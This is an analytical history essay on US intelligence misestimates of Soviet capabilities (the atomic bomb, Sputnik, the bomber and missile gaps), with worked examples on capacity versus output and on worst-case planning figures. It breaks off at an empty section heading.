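Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war tended to give shorter forecasts. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated in 1946 that the Soviets would need five years to build a bomb. Gordin doubts that they understood the problem better than Groves, because the industrial obstacles Groves listed were the ones that most delayed the Soviets. But Arthur Compton, also a physicist, who had directed the laboratory that built the first reactor, said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

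### Weighing the causes

The agencies' most probable date was 46 months late. The first ten of those months run from the test to mid-1950, the earliest date in the later estimates. Lowenhaupt says this date depended on a general feeling that the first Soviet reactor had started in mid-to-late 1947, at least six months after it did. That error is enough to explain most or all of the ten months. The other 36 months are the agencies' allowance for the Soviets being slower than the Americans.

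Neither Steury nor Lowenhaupt divides those three years among causes, so any division is a matter of judgment. The uranium assumption, together with faith in the export controls, probably accounts for the largest share. In 1947 the analysts themselves gave it as their reason for disbelieving the calcium evidence. They also thought the lack of good ore cancelled whatever the Soviets had gained from German scientists. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained of an "almost total failure" and blamed estimates of Soviet ore that rested wholly on geological reasoning.

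The British made the same assumption. In July 1948 their Joint Intelligence Committee forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, based mainly, Steury says, on the limited supply of uranium. If that was the committee's most likely date, it was two and a half years closer to the actual date than the American one, and something besides uranium must have led the Americans to predict 1953. If it was the earliest date, it was six months further off than the American equivalent. Either way, the British forecast was also too late, and Britain had not yet built a bomb, so the error did not depend on American habits alone.

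Low regard for the Soviets could explain part of the difference. In November 1947 Hanson Baldwin of the New York Times reported that government officials thought the Soviets lacked the engineers, machine tools and productive workers to build a bomb within a few years. This prejudice is hard to separate from reasonable doubt about a country that had just lost much of its industry. The analysts also had at least one report that suggested delays. Hillenkoetter told Truman that in the summer of 1947 "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress.

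Inattention explains less of the error. Steury counts about 80 ORE estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb. The Berlin blockade and the Italian election took up much of the office's effort in that period. But a small group of nuclear specialists worked on the subject throughout, and they produced the mid-1953 estimate. More attention from ORE's generalists might only have spread the same estimate more widely.

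Steury also suggests that analysts who came from science, and were used to hard data, may have been unused to information from spies and informers. The Bitterfeld case offers little support for this. The analysts interviewed the plant's engineers repeatedly, had an American laboratory test samples of the calcium, and matched the informants' descriptions to wartime aerial photographs. The British also ran an agent inside the plant who supplied shipping figures box by box. Both countries believed their sources about the calcium but still assumed that the Soviets did not have enough uranium to go with it.

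Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues stress in *Book Review Roundtable* that the Soviet program was also an exceptionally difficult target. Houghton blames the misjudgment on the breakup of Groves's wartime intelligence organization, which had correctly judged the German bomb program to be far behind. The reviewers answer that the Americans became sure about Germany only after their armies had captured its scientists and laboratories. No one could inspect Soviet laboratories in the same way, and Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, describes analysts trying to follow the German scientists in the Soviet Union through intercepted and heavily censored letters. Poor access is a good explanation for the six-month mistake about the first reactor but not for the three years the agencies added, since a lack of evidence is a reason to widen an estimate's range in both directions.

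Mirror imaging alone explains little of the forecast. Analysts who applied only the American timetable would have missed the date by only months. Mirror imaging did more harm when analysts interpreted particular clues, especially the extraction plant and the purity of the calcium. Either clue might have led the agencies to take the possibility of an early test more seriously.

The analysts also allowed for differences between the Soviet and American programs when they saw a reason to. In July 1949 they assumed that the Soviets would leave uranium in their reactors long enough to get twice as much plutonium per ton as the United States had been getting. This practice was riskier, and American engineers were only then adopting it. Arneson explained that a country short of uranium should be more willing to take the risk. The reasoning was sound, but it relied on the same exaggerated estimate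 of the Soviet uranium shortage.

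## Surprise and misjudgment in the case of Sputnik

In August 1969 Senator Thomas Dodd gave the Senate a list of what he considered failures of US intelligence. It included the first Soviet atomic bomb and Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on October 4, 1957. Both events surprised Americans, but for different reasons. In 1949 the agencies misjudged the bomb's most probable date by almost four years. But in March 1957 they wrote that the Soviets could launch a satellite that year, and most of the people Sputnik shocked had never heard of that estimate.

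### Forecasts of a Soviet satellite

The Soviet Union was open about its plan to launch a satellite. In October 1954 an international scientific council called for satellite launches during the International Geophysical Year, a joint research program that would run from July 1957 to December 1958. The White House announced in July 1955 that the United States would launch one, and Moscow soon announced that it would too. In the summer of 1957 a Soviet scientist told the domestic press that the launch would come "in the next few months".

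*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces what American officials expected. Many of the forecasts came from the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence (OSI).

| Date | Document | When the Soviets could launch |
|---|---|---|
| September 1954 | Memo by the CIA's Richard Bissell | within three years |
| December 1955 | NIE | by 1958 |
| January 1956 | OSI paper for the Defense Department | late 1956 or early 1957, if they spared no cost or effort |
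| October 1956 | OSI memo | early 1957 |
| January 1957 | CIA briefing for the National Security Council | early 1957 |
| March 1957 | NIE | in 1957 |

The last of these, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957), added that the Soviets would probably make a major effort to be first. The estimators inferred that the Soviets could orbit a satellite from the missile skills they already credited them with. Orbiting a satellite involves many of the same problems as building a long-range missile, but not re-entry, because a satellite, unlike a warhead, does not have to survive a fall through the atmosphere.

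Replying to Dodd in 1969, Smith called this a praiseworthy piece of estimating from very scanty information. He had been more modest in 1958, in an internal review that Garthoff identifies as his. He wrote that the agencies were very proud of themselves after the launch, but had said only that the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957, not that they would. Only a launch before 1957 could clearly have proved that estimate wrong, because if the Soviets had waited until 1959, nobody could have shown that they had been unable to launch in 1957.

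### What the White House knew about the date

In April 1957 CIA analysts saw signs that the Soviets were preparing a launch but couldn't tell whether it would be a missile or a satellite. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, briefed President Eisenhower in May on activity at Tyuratam, a new test range in Kazakhstan. On July 5 he wrote to the Pentagon that the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence did not have enough evidence to give a probable launch date. Twelve days later a CIA report quoted a Soviet scientist as saying "we will launch it this September or October". On September 30 another report left the impression that the satellite was still being tested.

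In June 1957, OSI published an article about Soviet preparations for an "early launching", but the article treated the Soviet scientist's timeline of the "next few months" with caution. Dulles's letter followed about a week later. The CIA's introduction to its declassified Sputnik papers is therefore too generous in claiming that OSI reported that June that a launch was imminent.

Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, said in an interview years later that her office had the launch window, September 20 to October 4, by May 1957. She said the head of OSI's missile division refused to circulate it because he didn't believe anything the Soviets said publicly. Ryan and Keeley found no report that specific from before July. The July report supports part of her account, and if the rest is right, the agency had a good date and discounted it because of its source.

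Eisenhower had heard about the program but had no launch date. In *The President's News Conference* of October 9, a reporter asked whether he had known that a launch was imminent. Eisenhower (1957) answered "Not imminent" and said various people had been telling him for months that the Soviets were working on it. The next day Dulles told the National Security Council (1957) that the launch had not come as a surprise. According to the minutes, he said the agencies had estimated the previous November that the Soviets could launch at any time after November 1957, which was a month later than the actual launch. Either Dulles or the note-taker seems to have got the forecast wrong, since the CIA had given the date as early 1957 or simply 1957 in its documents from October 1956 onward.

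Ryan and Keeley, writing in the CIA's own journal, count the episode as an intelligence success. The National Security Archive is harsher in its introduction to David (2020), in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, saying that the United States missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the time. This is fair as a description of what American equipment could detect. The agencies could not track a rocket fired from Tyuratam. They learned of the first Soviet ICBM test, on August 21, from a Soviet news agency five days later, and of another from a remark Khrushchev made to a French politician. They learned of Sputnik from the Soviet announcement, which came after the satellite had circled the earth twice. The agencies had, however, expected the Soviets to launch a satellite.

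### The missile forecast before and after the launch

Garthoff judges that the same estimators also came close to the truth on the more important question of when the Soviets would have ICBMs ready for use, which they forecast for 1960 or 1961. But Smith recalls that the first of these estimates, in 1954, predicted that an ICBM would be ready for production in about 1963 and gave 1960 only as the earliest possible date. Garthoff's verdict therefore fits the estimates of 1955 and 1957 better than the one of 1954. Even in 1957, the estimators defined their date as the earliest probable year in which a single unit could have one or more missiles.

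In the March 1957 NIE, the estimators admitted that they had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM. Nine days later, the agencies' *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-5-57* (1957) reported an "almost total lack of firm evidence." The estimators had relied on American missile experience and on what they thought the Soviet military needed, Soviet scientists could do and the economy could support. They assumed that a continuous Soviet program had begun in 1948. They also knew that German engineers in the Soviet Union had worked in 1949 on a missile with a 100-ton motor and a range of 1,600 nautical miles. The ICBM the estimators imagined had two such motors in its first stage and a 35-ton motor in its second.

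Using American experience to fill the gaps seems not to have made the estimated date less accurate, though it could easily have misled the analysts, as it misled those who dismissed calutrons in Iraq. The analogy was reasonable because both countries had started from the same German rockets and faced the same physics. Still, with so little evidence, the close match between the estimated and actual dates must owe something to luck.

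The agencies made their serious errors after Sputnik, when they estimated too early a date and far too many missiles. Yet they had already allowed for a satellite launch in 1957, and an event a forecaster expects should change her other forecasts less than one she had thought impossible.

Some of the news from the Soviet Union that autumn did justify a revision. The ICBM test in August showed that a full-sized missile existed, which justified moving the date forward somewhat. The rockets were also more powerful than the agencies had supposed. In March they had estimated that a future Soviet ICBM could carry a payload of 1,500 pounds over 5,500 nautical miles. The weight of Sputnik 2, launched on November 3, implied that the same rocket could carry a 2,000-pound warhead that far. Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, had already told the National Security Council in October that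 Soviet long-range rocketry was more advanced than the government had thought. To that extent Sputnik did expose a misjudgment of how much a Soviet rocket could lift, but not of how soon the Soviets would have a force of them.

### What people concluded about missiles

Within two weeks of the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported that people widely accepted Soviet claims of scientific superiority and that America's allies feared a shift in the military balance. Khrushchev encouraged these fears by saying bombers now belonged in museums, and a reporter asked Eisenhower whether the American bomber force was outmoded. Congressman William Minshall said the CIA had been "asleep at the switch", and Senator Stuart Symington wanted a special session of Congress and a "missile czar".

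Alarmed observers reasoned from the satellite to the rocket that had launched it, then to a missile that could hit the United States, and finally to a large force of such missiles. The first step was sound, since Sputnik weighed about 184 pounds. That impressed American scientists so much that some doubted the figure. Eisenhower told the Council that a senior Soviet scientist had put it down to a misplaced decimal point on the American side, but nobody at the meeting seemed to doubt the weight. Eisenhower publicly acknowledged that the launch proved the Soviets had very powerful rockets.

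Connecting the satellite with missiles was also right, because the Soviets had combined the two programs, as both Dulles and Quarles told the Council. The United States had kept its satellite project separate from its military missiles, so an American launch would have provided little evidence about American ICBMs.

A rocket that can orbit a satellite is still not a usable weapon, because the satellite did not have to survive re-entry or hit a target. The Soviets claimed that their August missile had re-entered successfully and landed in the target area, but Eisenhower pointed out that they could define a target area of any size. Without knowing the missile's accuracy, he said, "you know nothing at all about their usefulness in warfare."

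The last step, inferring a large missile force, had almost no support. To estimate numbers, analysts needed to know about factories, launch sites and the plans of Soviet leaders. The March post-mortem described the specific evidence on missile production as extremely limited, and Sputnik added nothing to it, because a country needs only one working rocket to launch a satellite. Sputnik's rocket was derived from the first Soviet ICBM, a bulky missile, and the Soviets had deployed only four of those ICBMs by 1961.

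Many people also concluded that the United States had fallen behind in missiles generally. This had some basis, since a panel of experts told Dulles that American experience with ballistic missiles lagged Soviet experience by two to three years. But the order in which the two countries launched satellites was poor evidence for it, because in 1955 the administration had chosen Vanguard, a Navy project with better scientific instruments, over an Army proposal that used an existing rocket and could have been ready a year earlier. After Sputnik the administration let the Army try, and the Army put the first American satellite into orbit on January 31, 1958.

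### Why a forecast event still came as a shock

Secrecy explains part of the public's surprise. The estimates were classified, and only a few senior members of Congress had heard about the satellite. Minshall was almost certainly not among them. In November Dulles advised Eisenhower to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites. The disclosure might have calmed the critics, but Eisenhower refused.

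Secrecy can't fully explain the surprise, because the Soviet plan to launch a satellite was public. In their announcement of the launch, which Nebraska Studies reproduces, the Soviets noted that the press had already reported the plan. On the day of the launch, the New York Times ran a front-page story about a Soviet scientist's briefing on his country's rocket research. Americans who paid attention could have known that a satellite was coming, but reading about it as science news did not prepare them to see a Soviet one overhead.

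Administration officials had expected the launch but not the amount of public concern, according to NASA's introduction to Dulles's *Draft Statements on the Soviet Satellite* (1957), which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, Allen's brother, sent to the White House. They had received plenty of warning about this too. Bissell had urged the United States in 1954 to launch first for prestige. The government's satellite policy of May 1955 stated that the first country to launch would gain considerable prestige and psychological benefits. Nelson Rockefeller, then an adviser to Eisenhower, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose." In May 1957 the National Security Council (1957) heard that the Soviets could use a satellite to boast about their scientists if the United States did not try to launch one. Eisenhower had considered these arguments but thought that scientific results and the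 secrecy of the missile program mattered more.

Herbert Scoville, a senior OSI scientist, told CIA trainees in 1961 that Sputnik was a case "where we guessed right, but still did not succeed." He thought policymakers would have paid more attention to harder facts. Ryan and Keeley doubt that such facts would have changed Eisenhower's mind, and the president's stated priorities suggest they are right.

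The size of a shock depends on what the public expected and how much it cares, so it is a poor measure of how wrong the estimators were. It also tends to miss overestimates, because a rival that builds a weapon sooner than predicted provides a test or launch to report, while no single event reveals that it has built far fewer weapons than predicted. Dodd's list consisted almost entirely of unwelcome events, and he told the Senate that US intelligence had overstated the Soviet threat only in "very rare periods", such as that of the missile estimates after 1957. Garthoff compared the estimates with the forces the Soviets actually built and found errors in both directions, including overestimates of Soviet submarines, aircraft carriers, fighter interceptors and heavy bombers, all made between 1954 and 1957.

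## Capacity and output in the bomber gap

Between 1955 and 1957, US agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers able to attack the United States from Soviet territory. Garthoff reports that it never had more than 150 in service, plus about 50 tankers. The overestimate led to a public outcry in the United States, where people called the supposed Soviet lead the "bomber gap". The error came partly from confusing capacity with output, but the estimators' own papers show that they relied even more on a belief about what Soviet leaders wanted.

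### From capacity to output

An analyst who treats capacity as output leaves out some of the factors that connect the two:

output = capacity × share assigned to the product × rate of use × yield × time

Capacity here is the number of units a month the plant could produce if all of it made one product at full speed. The share is the fraction of the plant that managers assign to that product, and the rate of use is how fast that part runs compared with its full speed. Yield is the fraction of units that pass inspection.

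Suppose a plant could build 20 bombers a month. Its managers give half the plant to bombers and run that half at 60 percent of its maximum, and 90 percent of the aircraft pass inspection. In three years the plant delivers 20 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 36, or about 194 bombers. An outsider who knows only the capacity and the time may set the other factors to one:

| Factors set to one | Bombers in three years |
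|---|---|
| None | 194 |
| Share | 389 |
| Share and rate of use | 648 |
| Share, rate of use and yield | 720 |

Her answer is 3.7 times too high. She may not realize that she has assumed anything, because leaving a factor out of the calculation has the same effect as setting it to one. Each omission raises the answer, since none of the three fractions can exceed one. An analyst who deliberately picks an alarming value for every factor gets a similar result.

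### The fly-past of 1955

The Soviet Union had two new heavy bombers in 1955. American analysts called them the Bison, which had four jet engines, and the Bear, which had four turboprops (jet engines that turn propellers). In 1954 US estimators had forecast that the Soviets would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. They were nearly right. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of Soviet strategic policy in the 1950s, the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all.

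The forecast rose after an air display in Moscow in 1955. About ten Bisons seem to have flown past the reviewing stand repeatedly in different formations, and observers concluded that the Soviets had at least 20. Because some of an air force's planes are always under repair, analysts assumed that as much as half the fleet was on the ground, which raised the estimate to up to 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons that existed at the time, and the Soviets had apparently made a special effort to get them all flying.

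Accounts of the trick vary. In Arms Control Wonk's version (2012), ten Bears and Bisons flew past six times. In any case, the trick can't explain the forecasts that followed. On April 26, 1956, competent observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together, so the Soviets soon had more than 20 Bisons. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), the agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviets had tricked them into estimating about 40 Bisons for July 1956, because the Soviets had passed up easy ways to push the figure higher and had let them see evidence that lowered it. By then the agencies' count of existing bombers was roughly right, but their forecast for 1960 was wrong.

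### Inferring production from plants

Floor space limits how many large aircraft workers can assemble at once. If a hall holds 12 bombers and each takes three months to assemble, the hall can turn out four a month. Workers also speed up as they repeat a job, so production of a new aircraft normally starts low and climbs.

CIA analysts based the shape of that climb on the American aircraft industry's experience since the Second World War. The CIA's *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc*, issued in July 1956, described new Soviet fighters as advancing along a "production acceleration curve". American experience is a fair guide to how fast a factory can increase its output, but not to whether its managers want to. Once an analyst sets a starting date, the curve adds aircraft to the estimate every month, even if nobody has seen them.

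The July paper estimated that the Soviets built 13 Bisons in the first quarter of 1956 and 16 in the second, for a total of 56 since production began. Evidence that arrived too late for the main text suggested that the Moscow plant that built them had made fewer than 10 in those six months and that the total was at most about 35. The analysts did not explain how much of the higher figure came from the American curve, so the curve is only a likely cause. They had already cut the total through the end of 1955 to 27 at most, partly because observers had seen so few Bisons at the plant.

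American output at the time should have made the analysts more cautious. They estimated that Soviet plants had built 67 heavy bombers, including Bears, in the first half of 1956. Their own comparison table showed that the US military had accepted 16 from American factories in the same period.

### Ten bombers a month

In March 1956 the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in operational units by mid-1959. They based the forecast on Soviet "capabilities to produce and requirements" and the available intelligence, according to the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956). They expected the plants to build 1,160 heavy bombers by then, so the forecast of 700 in units allowed for the difference between building an aircraft and having it ready in a unit. They also wrote that they could not be confident that the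 Soviets would have such a force.

In January 1957 US estimators raised their forecast to 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. They thought the Soviets had about 40 Bisons in October 1956, so to reach 500 the factories would have to build more than 10 a month for 45 months. The factories were actually building two or three a month, and that rate had been roughly constant for some time. The estimators wrote in the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957) that the Soviets were capable of producing 800 heavy bombers, but would have to assign more aircraft plants to the task.

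The chief of Army intelligence dissented. He pointed out that to reach the majority's forecast of 500 Bisons, the Soviets would have to convert plants then making other aircraft and run every plant at or near its best rate. He wanted ranges of 180 to 500 Bisons and 240 to 300 Bears. The Bison plant would have reached about 180 by continuing at three a month.

His range was better than the single figure, but the Soviets did not reach even its lower end for either aircraft. They built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. The CIA briefing *Soviet Aircraft Production* (1959) concluded that Bear production had probably stopped in late 1956 or early 1957, around the time of the January estimate. A government can close a production line, so an analyst can't use even the current rate of output as a minimum for future years.

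### How the figures came down

In July 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons, although the US Air Force claimed that the Soviets had almost 100. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* points out that the empty bases did not by themselves prove that the Soviets weren't producing bombers. US intelligence agencies believed that Soviet long-range bombers had about 27 home bases, so the planes had photographed only a third of them. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* goes too far in saying that the agency's photo interpreters could now end the controversy. The photographs were strong evidence against a fleet of 100 Bisons in 1956 but could show little about the fleet of 1960, and six months later the agencies raised their forecast for that fleet to 800.

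The CIA let only a small number of people see the photographs and kept the information out of its publications, so many analysts never had it. When the agency began giving out lower Bison figures in November 1956 without revealing the source, some members of Congress suggested that officials had either inflated the old figures to help the Air Force's budget or lowered the new ones to hold down spending.

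In May 1957 the officials in charge of national estimates believed that the Soviets had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears in operational units, though they noted that the figures based on observed deliveries were minimums. They had forecast about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by the middle of that year. In the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), they admitted that the Soviet program had "again lagged behind our estimates" and that this cast doubt on the figure of 800. But they put off revising that figure until the next full estimate because they expected better evidence on production within months.

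That evidence, along with closer study of the factories, brought the forecast down. CIA analysts devoted a 28-page paper to the Moscow plant alone, the CIA's *Production of Bison Aircraft at Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1958). In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the president's son compared the estimates of 1957 and 1958, which supply the last two rows here:

| Date of estimate | Heavy bombers expected | Expected by |
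|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | 700 | mid-1959 |
| January 1957 | 800 | mid-1960 |
| Late 1957 | 400–600, including tankers | 1960 |
| 1958 | 100–200, including tankers | 1960 |

American bomber production rose and fell with estimates of Soviet production. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson raised the production goal for the B-52, the main American heavy bomber, from 17 a month to 20. He later cut it to 15 and said US intelligence had overrated Soviet production, according to Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*.

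### Whether the Soviets wanted the bombers

Garthoff blames the overestimate on limited information combined with mistaken assumptions about what the Soviet military required. On this view, estimators first decided how many bombers the Soviets needed, then checked that the factories could build them.

The estimators described their reasoning in much the same way in their 1957 paper on deception, writing that the forecast for 1960 rested more on "deduction and argument" than on tangible evidence. They argued that the Soviets would build heavy bombers because they needed a force that could strike the United States and would have to rely mainly on bombers for some years. They added that even a wrong count of existing aircraft would have changed the forecast only slightly. In January 1957 they had also said that their figures were not the maximum the Soviets could reach with an all-out effort.

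The forecast for a smaller aircraft, the Badger, is stronger evidence that the estimators did not habitually treat capacity as output. The Badger was a medium-range jet bomber that could hit most American targets only on a one-way flight. Soviet factories were building it quickly, and the estimators calculated that at the current rate the bomber force would have its full complement of 700 by mid-1957. They still forecast 700 for 1960 because they supposed that any further production would go into reserve. A forecast based on capacity would have been much higher. By 1959 the CIA put total Badger production at about 1,800.

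The assumption about what the Soviets wanted therefore explains most of the error in the long-range forecasts. Reasoning from capacity contributed less, though it probably inflated the production figures for early 1956, and it let estimators treat 800 bombers as achievable when the factories were building a small fraction of the number needed.

The two mistakes overlap because what a government wants largely determines how much of a plant it assigns to a product and how hard it runs the plant. An analyst who is sure that a rival needs 800 bombers will set both factors high. Better evidence about the Moscow plant could fix a bad production figure, but to correct the forecast, analysts also needed to know that the Soviets never regarded the Bison as satisfactory and would soon decide to concentrate on missiles. The intelligence chiefs of the State Department, Army, Navy and Joint Staff added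 a note to the January 1957 estimate warning that the Soviets might put less effort into heavy bombers, but three of the four still accepted the figure of 800.

### Plants kept idle

A government may also pay for capacity that it doesn't intend to use right away. In the 1959 briefing, CIA analysts suggested that the Soviets might still be building a few heavy bombers to preserve their ability to produce more and to keep skilled workers together.

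Biological weapons give a state a stronger reason to keep plants in reserve. In 1956 US estimators noted that most biological agents do not survive long storage in large quantities, so an army at war would have to get most of its supply from working factories. A state that wants such weapons for a major war therefore needs much more plant capacity than it uses in peacetime.

The Soviet Union built some biological weapons plants to hold in reserve for war. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* reports that a second network of facilities, parallel to the military one, was begun in the early 1970s. Ken Alibek, a former senior official of that network, included a map of the sites in his memoir, *Biohazard*, and marked some as reserve facilities "to be activated in time of war". He was in a position to know, but the label does not show what a plant produced, and a reserve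 plant may have made small batches in peacetime. An outsider who multiplied the capacity of the equipment at these sites by the years since their construction would have credited the Soviets with far more material than a plant in reserve would make. Dismissing the plants as harmless because they were idle would also have been a mistake, since they were built for wartime production.

### Shortages treated as ceilings

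Estimates based on capacity can also be too low. Analysts who believe a rival is short of an essential material may assume the shortage limits its output, as they did with Soviet uranium before 1949. Garthoff lists Soviet uranium supply and uranium-235 production among the things US agencies were still underestimating in the mid-1950s.

In March 1957 the agencies applied similar reasoning to missiles. The CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate Number 11-5-57* (1957) states that a limited supply of electronic equipment would "seriously restrict" the extent and variety of Soviet missile production until about 1958. That may have been right, but a shortage of electronics limits missile production only as long as the government can't find more, design missiles that need less, or take equipment from other users. The estimate mentions competing demands for the equipment, which a government can override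 if it gives missiles a very high priority.

This mistake makes the analyst's estimate of capacity too low. She can't correct her output estimate by adjusting the share, the rate of use or the yield, because even setting all three to one only raises it to the mistaken capacity figure.

Capacity is a fair upper bound on output when analysts have good reason to think they have found all the plants, the rival can't get around the shortage that sets the limit, and the period is too short for it to build or convert more plants. The same conditions apply to computing power, which limits how many experiments an AI developer can run but doesn't show how many it does run. When these conditions hold, analysts can reject any claim above the bound, but they should date the bound and recalculate it whenever the rival opens a new plant or finds another source of what was scarce.

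## Worst-case estimates and rewards for alarm

Worst-case estimates rest on a judgment about which mistake would do more harm. Garthoff reports that US intelligence officers thought underestimating the worst Soviet threat could bring defeat, while overestimating it would only mean buying more insurance than the country needed.

### The least costly figure to plan on

Suppose that each missile by which a planner underestimates her rival costs her u, and each missile by which she overestimates it costs her o. If she raises her planning figure by one missile, she saves u if the rival turns out to have more than her old figure and loses o if it doesn't. She should keep raising the figure until the two sides balance:

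u × (chance that the rival has more) = o × (chance that it does not)

The two chances add up to one, so at the balance point the chance that the rival has no more than her figure is u/(u + o). Her figure is then called the u/(u + o) quantile. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is the median, which the rival is as likely to exceed as not. If an underestimate is nine times as bad as an overestimate, it is the 90th percentile, which the rival has one chance in ten of exceeding.

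In the earlier example, the missile plant has a 55 percent chance of building 40 missiles in a year, a 30 percent chance of building 60 and a 15 percent chance of building 100. The table gives the expected cost of planning for each number when o is 1.

| Planning figure | Cost if u is 1 | Cost if u is 5 | Cost if u is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 75 | 135 |
| 60 | 17 | 41 | 65 |
| 100 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

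The cheapest plan is 40 in the first column, 60 in the second and 100 in the third, although the odds are the same in all three.

A planner who chooses 100 may therefore be acting sensibly, but the number is a bad estimate because it mixes her beliefs about the plant with the consequences she faces if she guesses too high or too low. An arms control negotiator faces different consequences and can't work back from 100 to the figure he needs. If he doesn't know that the number already includes a safety margin, he may add another. Figures chosen this way also make a poor forecasting record. Even when the analyst judges the odds perfectly, nine out of ten 90th-percentile figures should turn out too high.

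Analysts can avoid the confusion by giving both figures. The Army's intelligence chief did so in a footnote to the State Department's August 1960 estimate of Soviet missiles, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. He believed that at the start of 1960 the Soviets could have launched only a few ICBMs in an emergency, probably from their test facilities. But he thought it prudent, for planning, to assume that their first operational missiles had been ready by then.

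### Margins that multiply

Most estimates of a secret program combine several uncertain factors, and an analyst who adds a margin to each can end up with a far larger overall margin than she intended. Suppose she estimates the size of a missile force by multiplying the number of plants, each plant's monthly output, the months of production, and the number of launchers that crews complete per missile. Assume the four factors are independent and lognormal, meaning the logarithm of each follows a bell curve, and that all four logarithms have the same standard deviation, s.

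The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above its middle. If the analyst sets all four factors at their 90th percentiles, the logarithm of her product lies 4 × 1.28s, or 5.13s, above its middle. High values of some factors tend to offset low values of others, so the standard deviation of that logarithm is only √4 × s, or 2s. Her figure is 5.13/2, or 2.56, standard deviations above the middle, which is close to the 99.5th percentile.

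If the 90th percentile of each factor is twice its median, her product is 16 times the median forecast, while the true 90th percentile of the product is only 4 times the median. She meant to leave a one in ten chance of being too low but left about one in 190. By the quantile rule, her figure is right only for someone who thinks underestimates are about 190 times as bad as overestimates.

The effect is weaker if the factors rise and fall together, as they might if a government ordered a crash program, and it disappears if they are perfectly correlated. It is stronger when the factors compete, because a rival that spends heavily on one weapon has less to spend on another.

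In 1982 CIA analysts found a similar problem in the forecasts of Soviet strategic weapons. Garthoff writes that the forecast for any one weapon might look reasonable, but the Soviets could have bought all of them only with a massive and very unlikely increase in spending. Even the forecasts that the estimators labeled "low" were too high in total. By 1986 the analysts had a method that combined the uncertainties by running thousands of random trials, and the head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote explaining the problem in that year's NIE, but the estimate was issued without it. The case matches the calculation only loosely, because the totals were sums of forecasts that the estimators had not each set at a stated percentile.

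### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, traces this supposed missile gap to Soviet secrecy and boasting, real Soviet success in missile tests, and biased analysis of the little that US agencies knew. In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, the agencies forecast 100 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, when the Soviets had four.

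Accounts differ on where the 500 came from. Smith thought it reflected expert opinion about what a country could manufacture. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, says that Air Force intelligence had earlier forecast 500 bombers and, when that forecast failed, applied the same number to missiles. Both accounts may be right. Analysts who believed that Moscow needed about 500 weapons to hit its American targets could have moved that number from bombers to missiles, and then asked experts whether Soviet factories could build that many.

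By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the maker of the American Atlas missile, told Allen Dulles that the true number must be much higher. In his company's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use, so six tests did not fit a forecast of 100 missiles within a year or two. Lanphier trusted the forecast. An interagency committee looked for more tests and found none, and over the following months Dulles and his staff concluded that the forecast was wrong. Kaplan notes that a large Soviet program would have improved the company's chances of a large missile contract. That was a reason to check Lanphier's claim, but he was right that six tests did not fit the forecast.

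Officials who lowered the forecast had to defend themselves in Congress. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates said there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. A week later, Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by asking why the method had changed. Dulles answered that the new figures also reflected better evidence. The new method was an improvement, but the change was incomplete. In the next NIE, the estimators still based the low end of their range on the output of one missile plant and the high end on the output of two.

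In August 1960 Air Force intelligence expected 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, Dulles 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Soviets had 91. The forecasts of June 1961, which Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter set beside the later count in a CIA history, were lower but still far apart:

| Date | Army and Navy | Main estimate | State Department | Air Force | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
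| Mid-1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | 75–125 | at least 120 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 300 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 200–450 | 550 | 91 |

The first row described that same month. Air Force intelligence also forecast as many as 1,450 Soviet launchers by mid-1966, a number the Soviets reached in 1971.

### Budgets, doctrine and thin evidence

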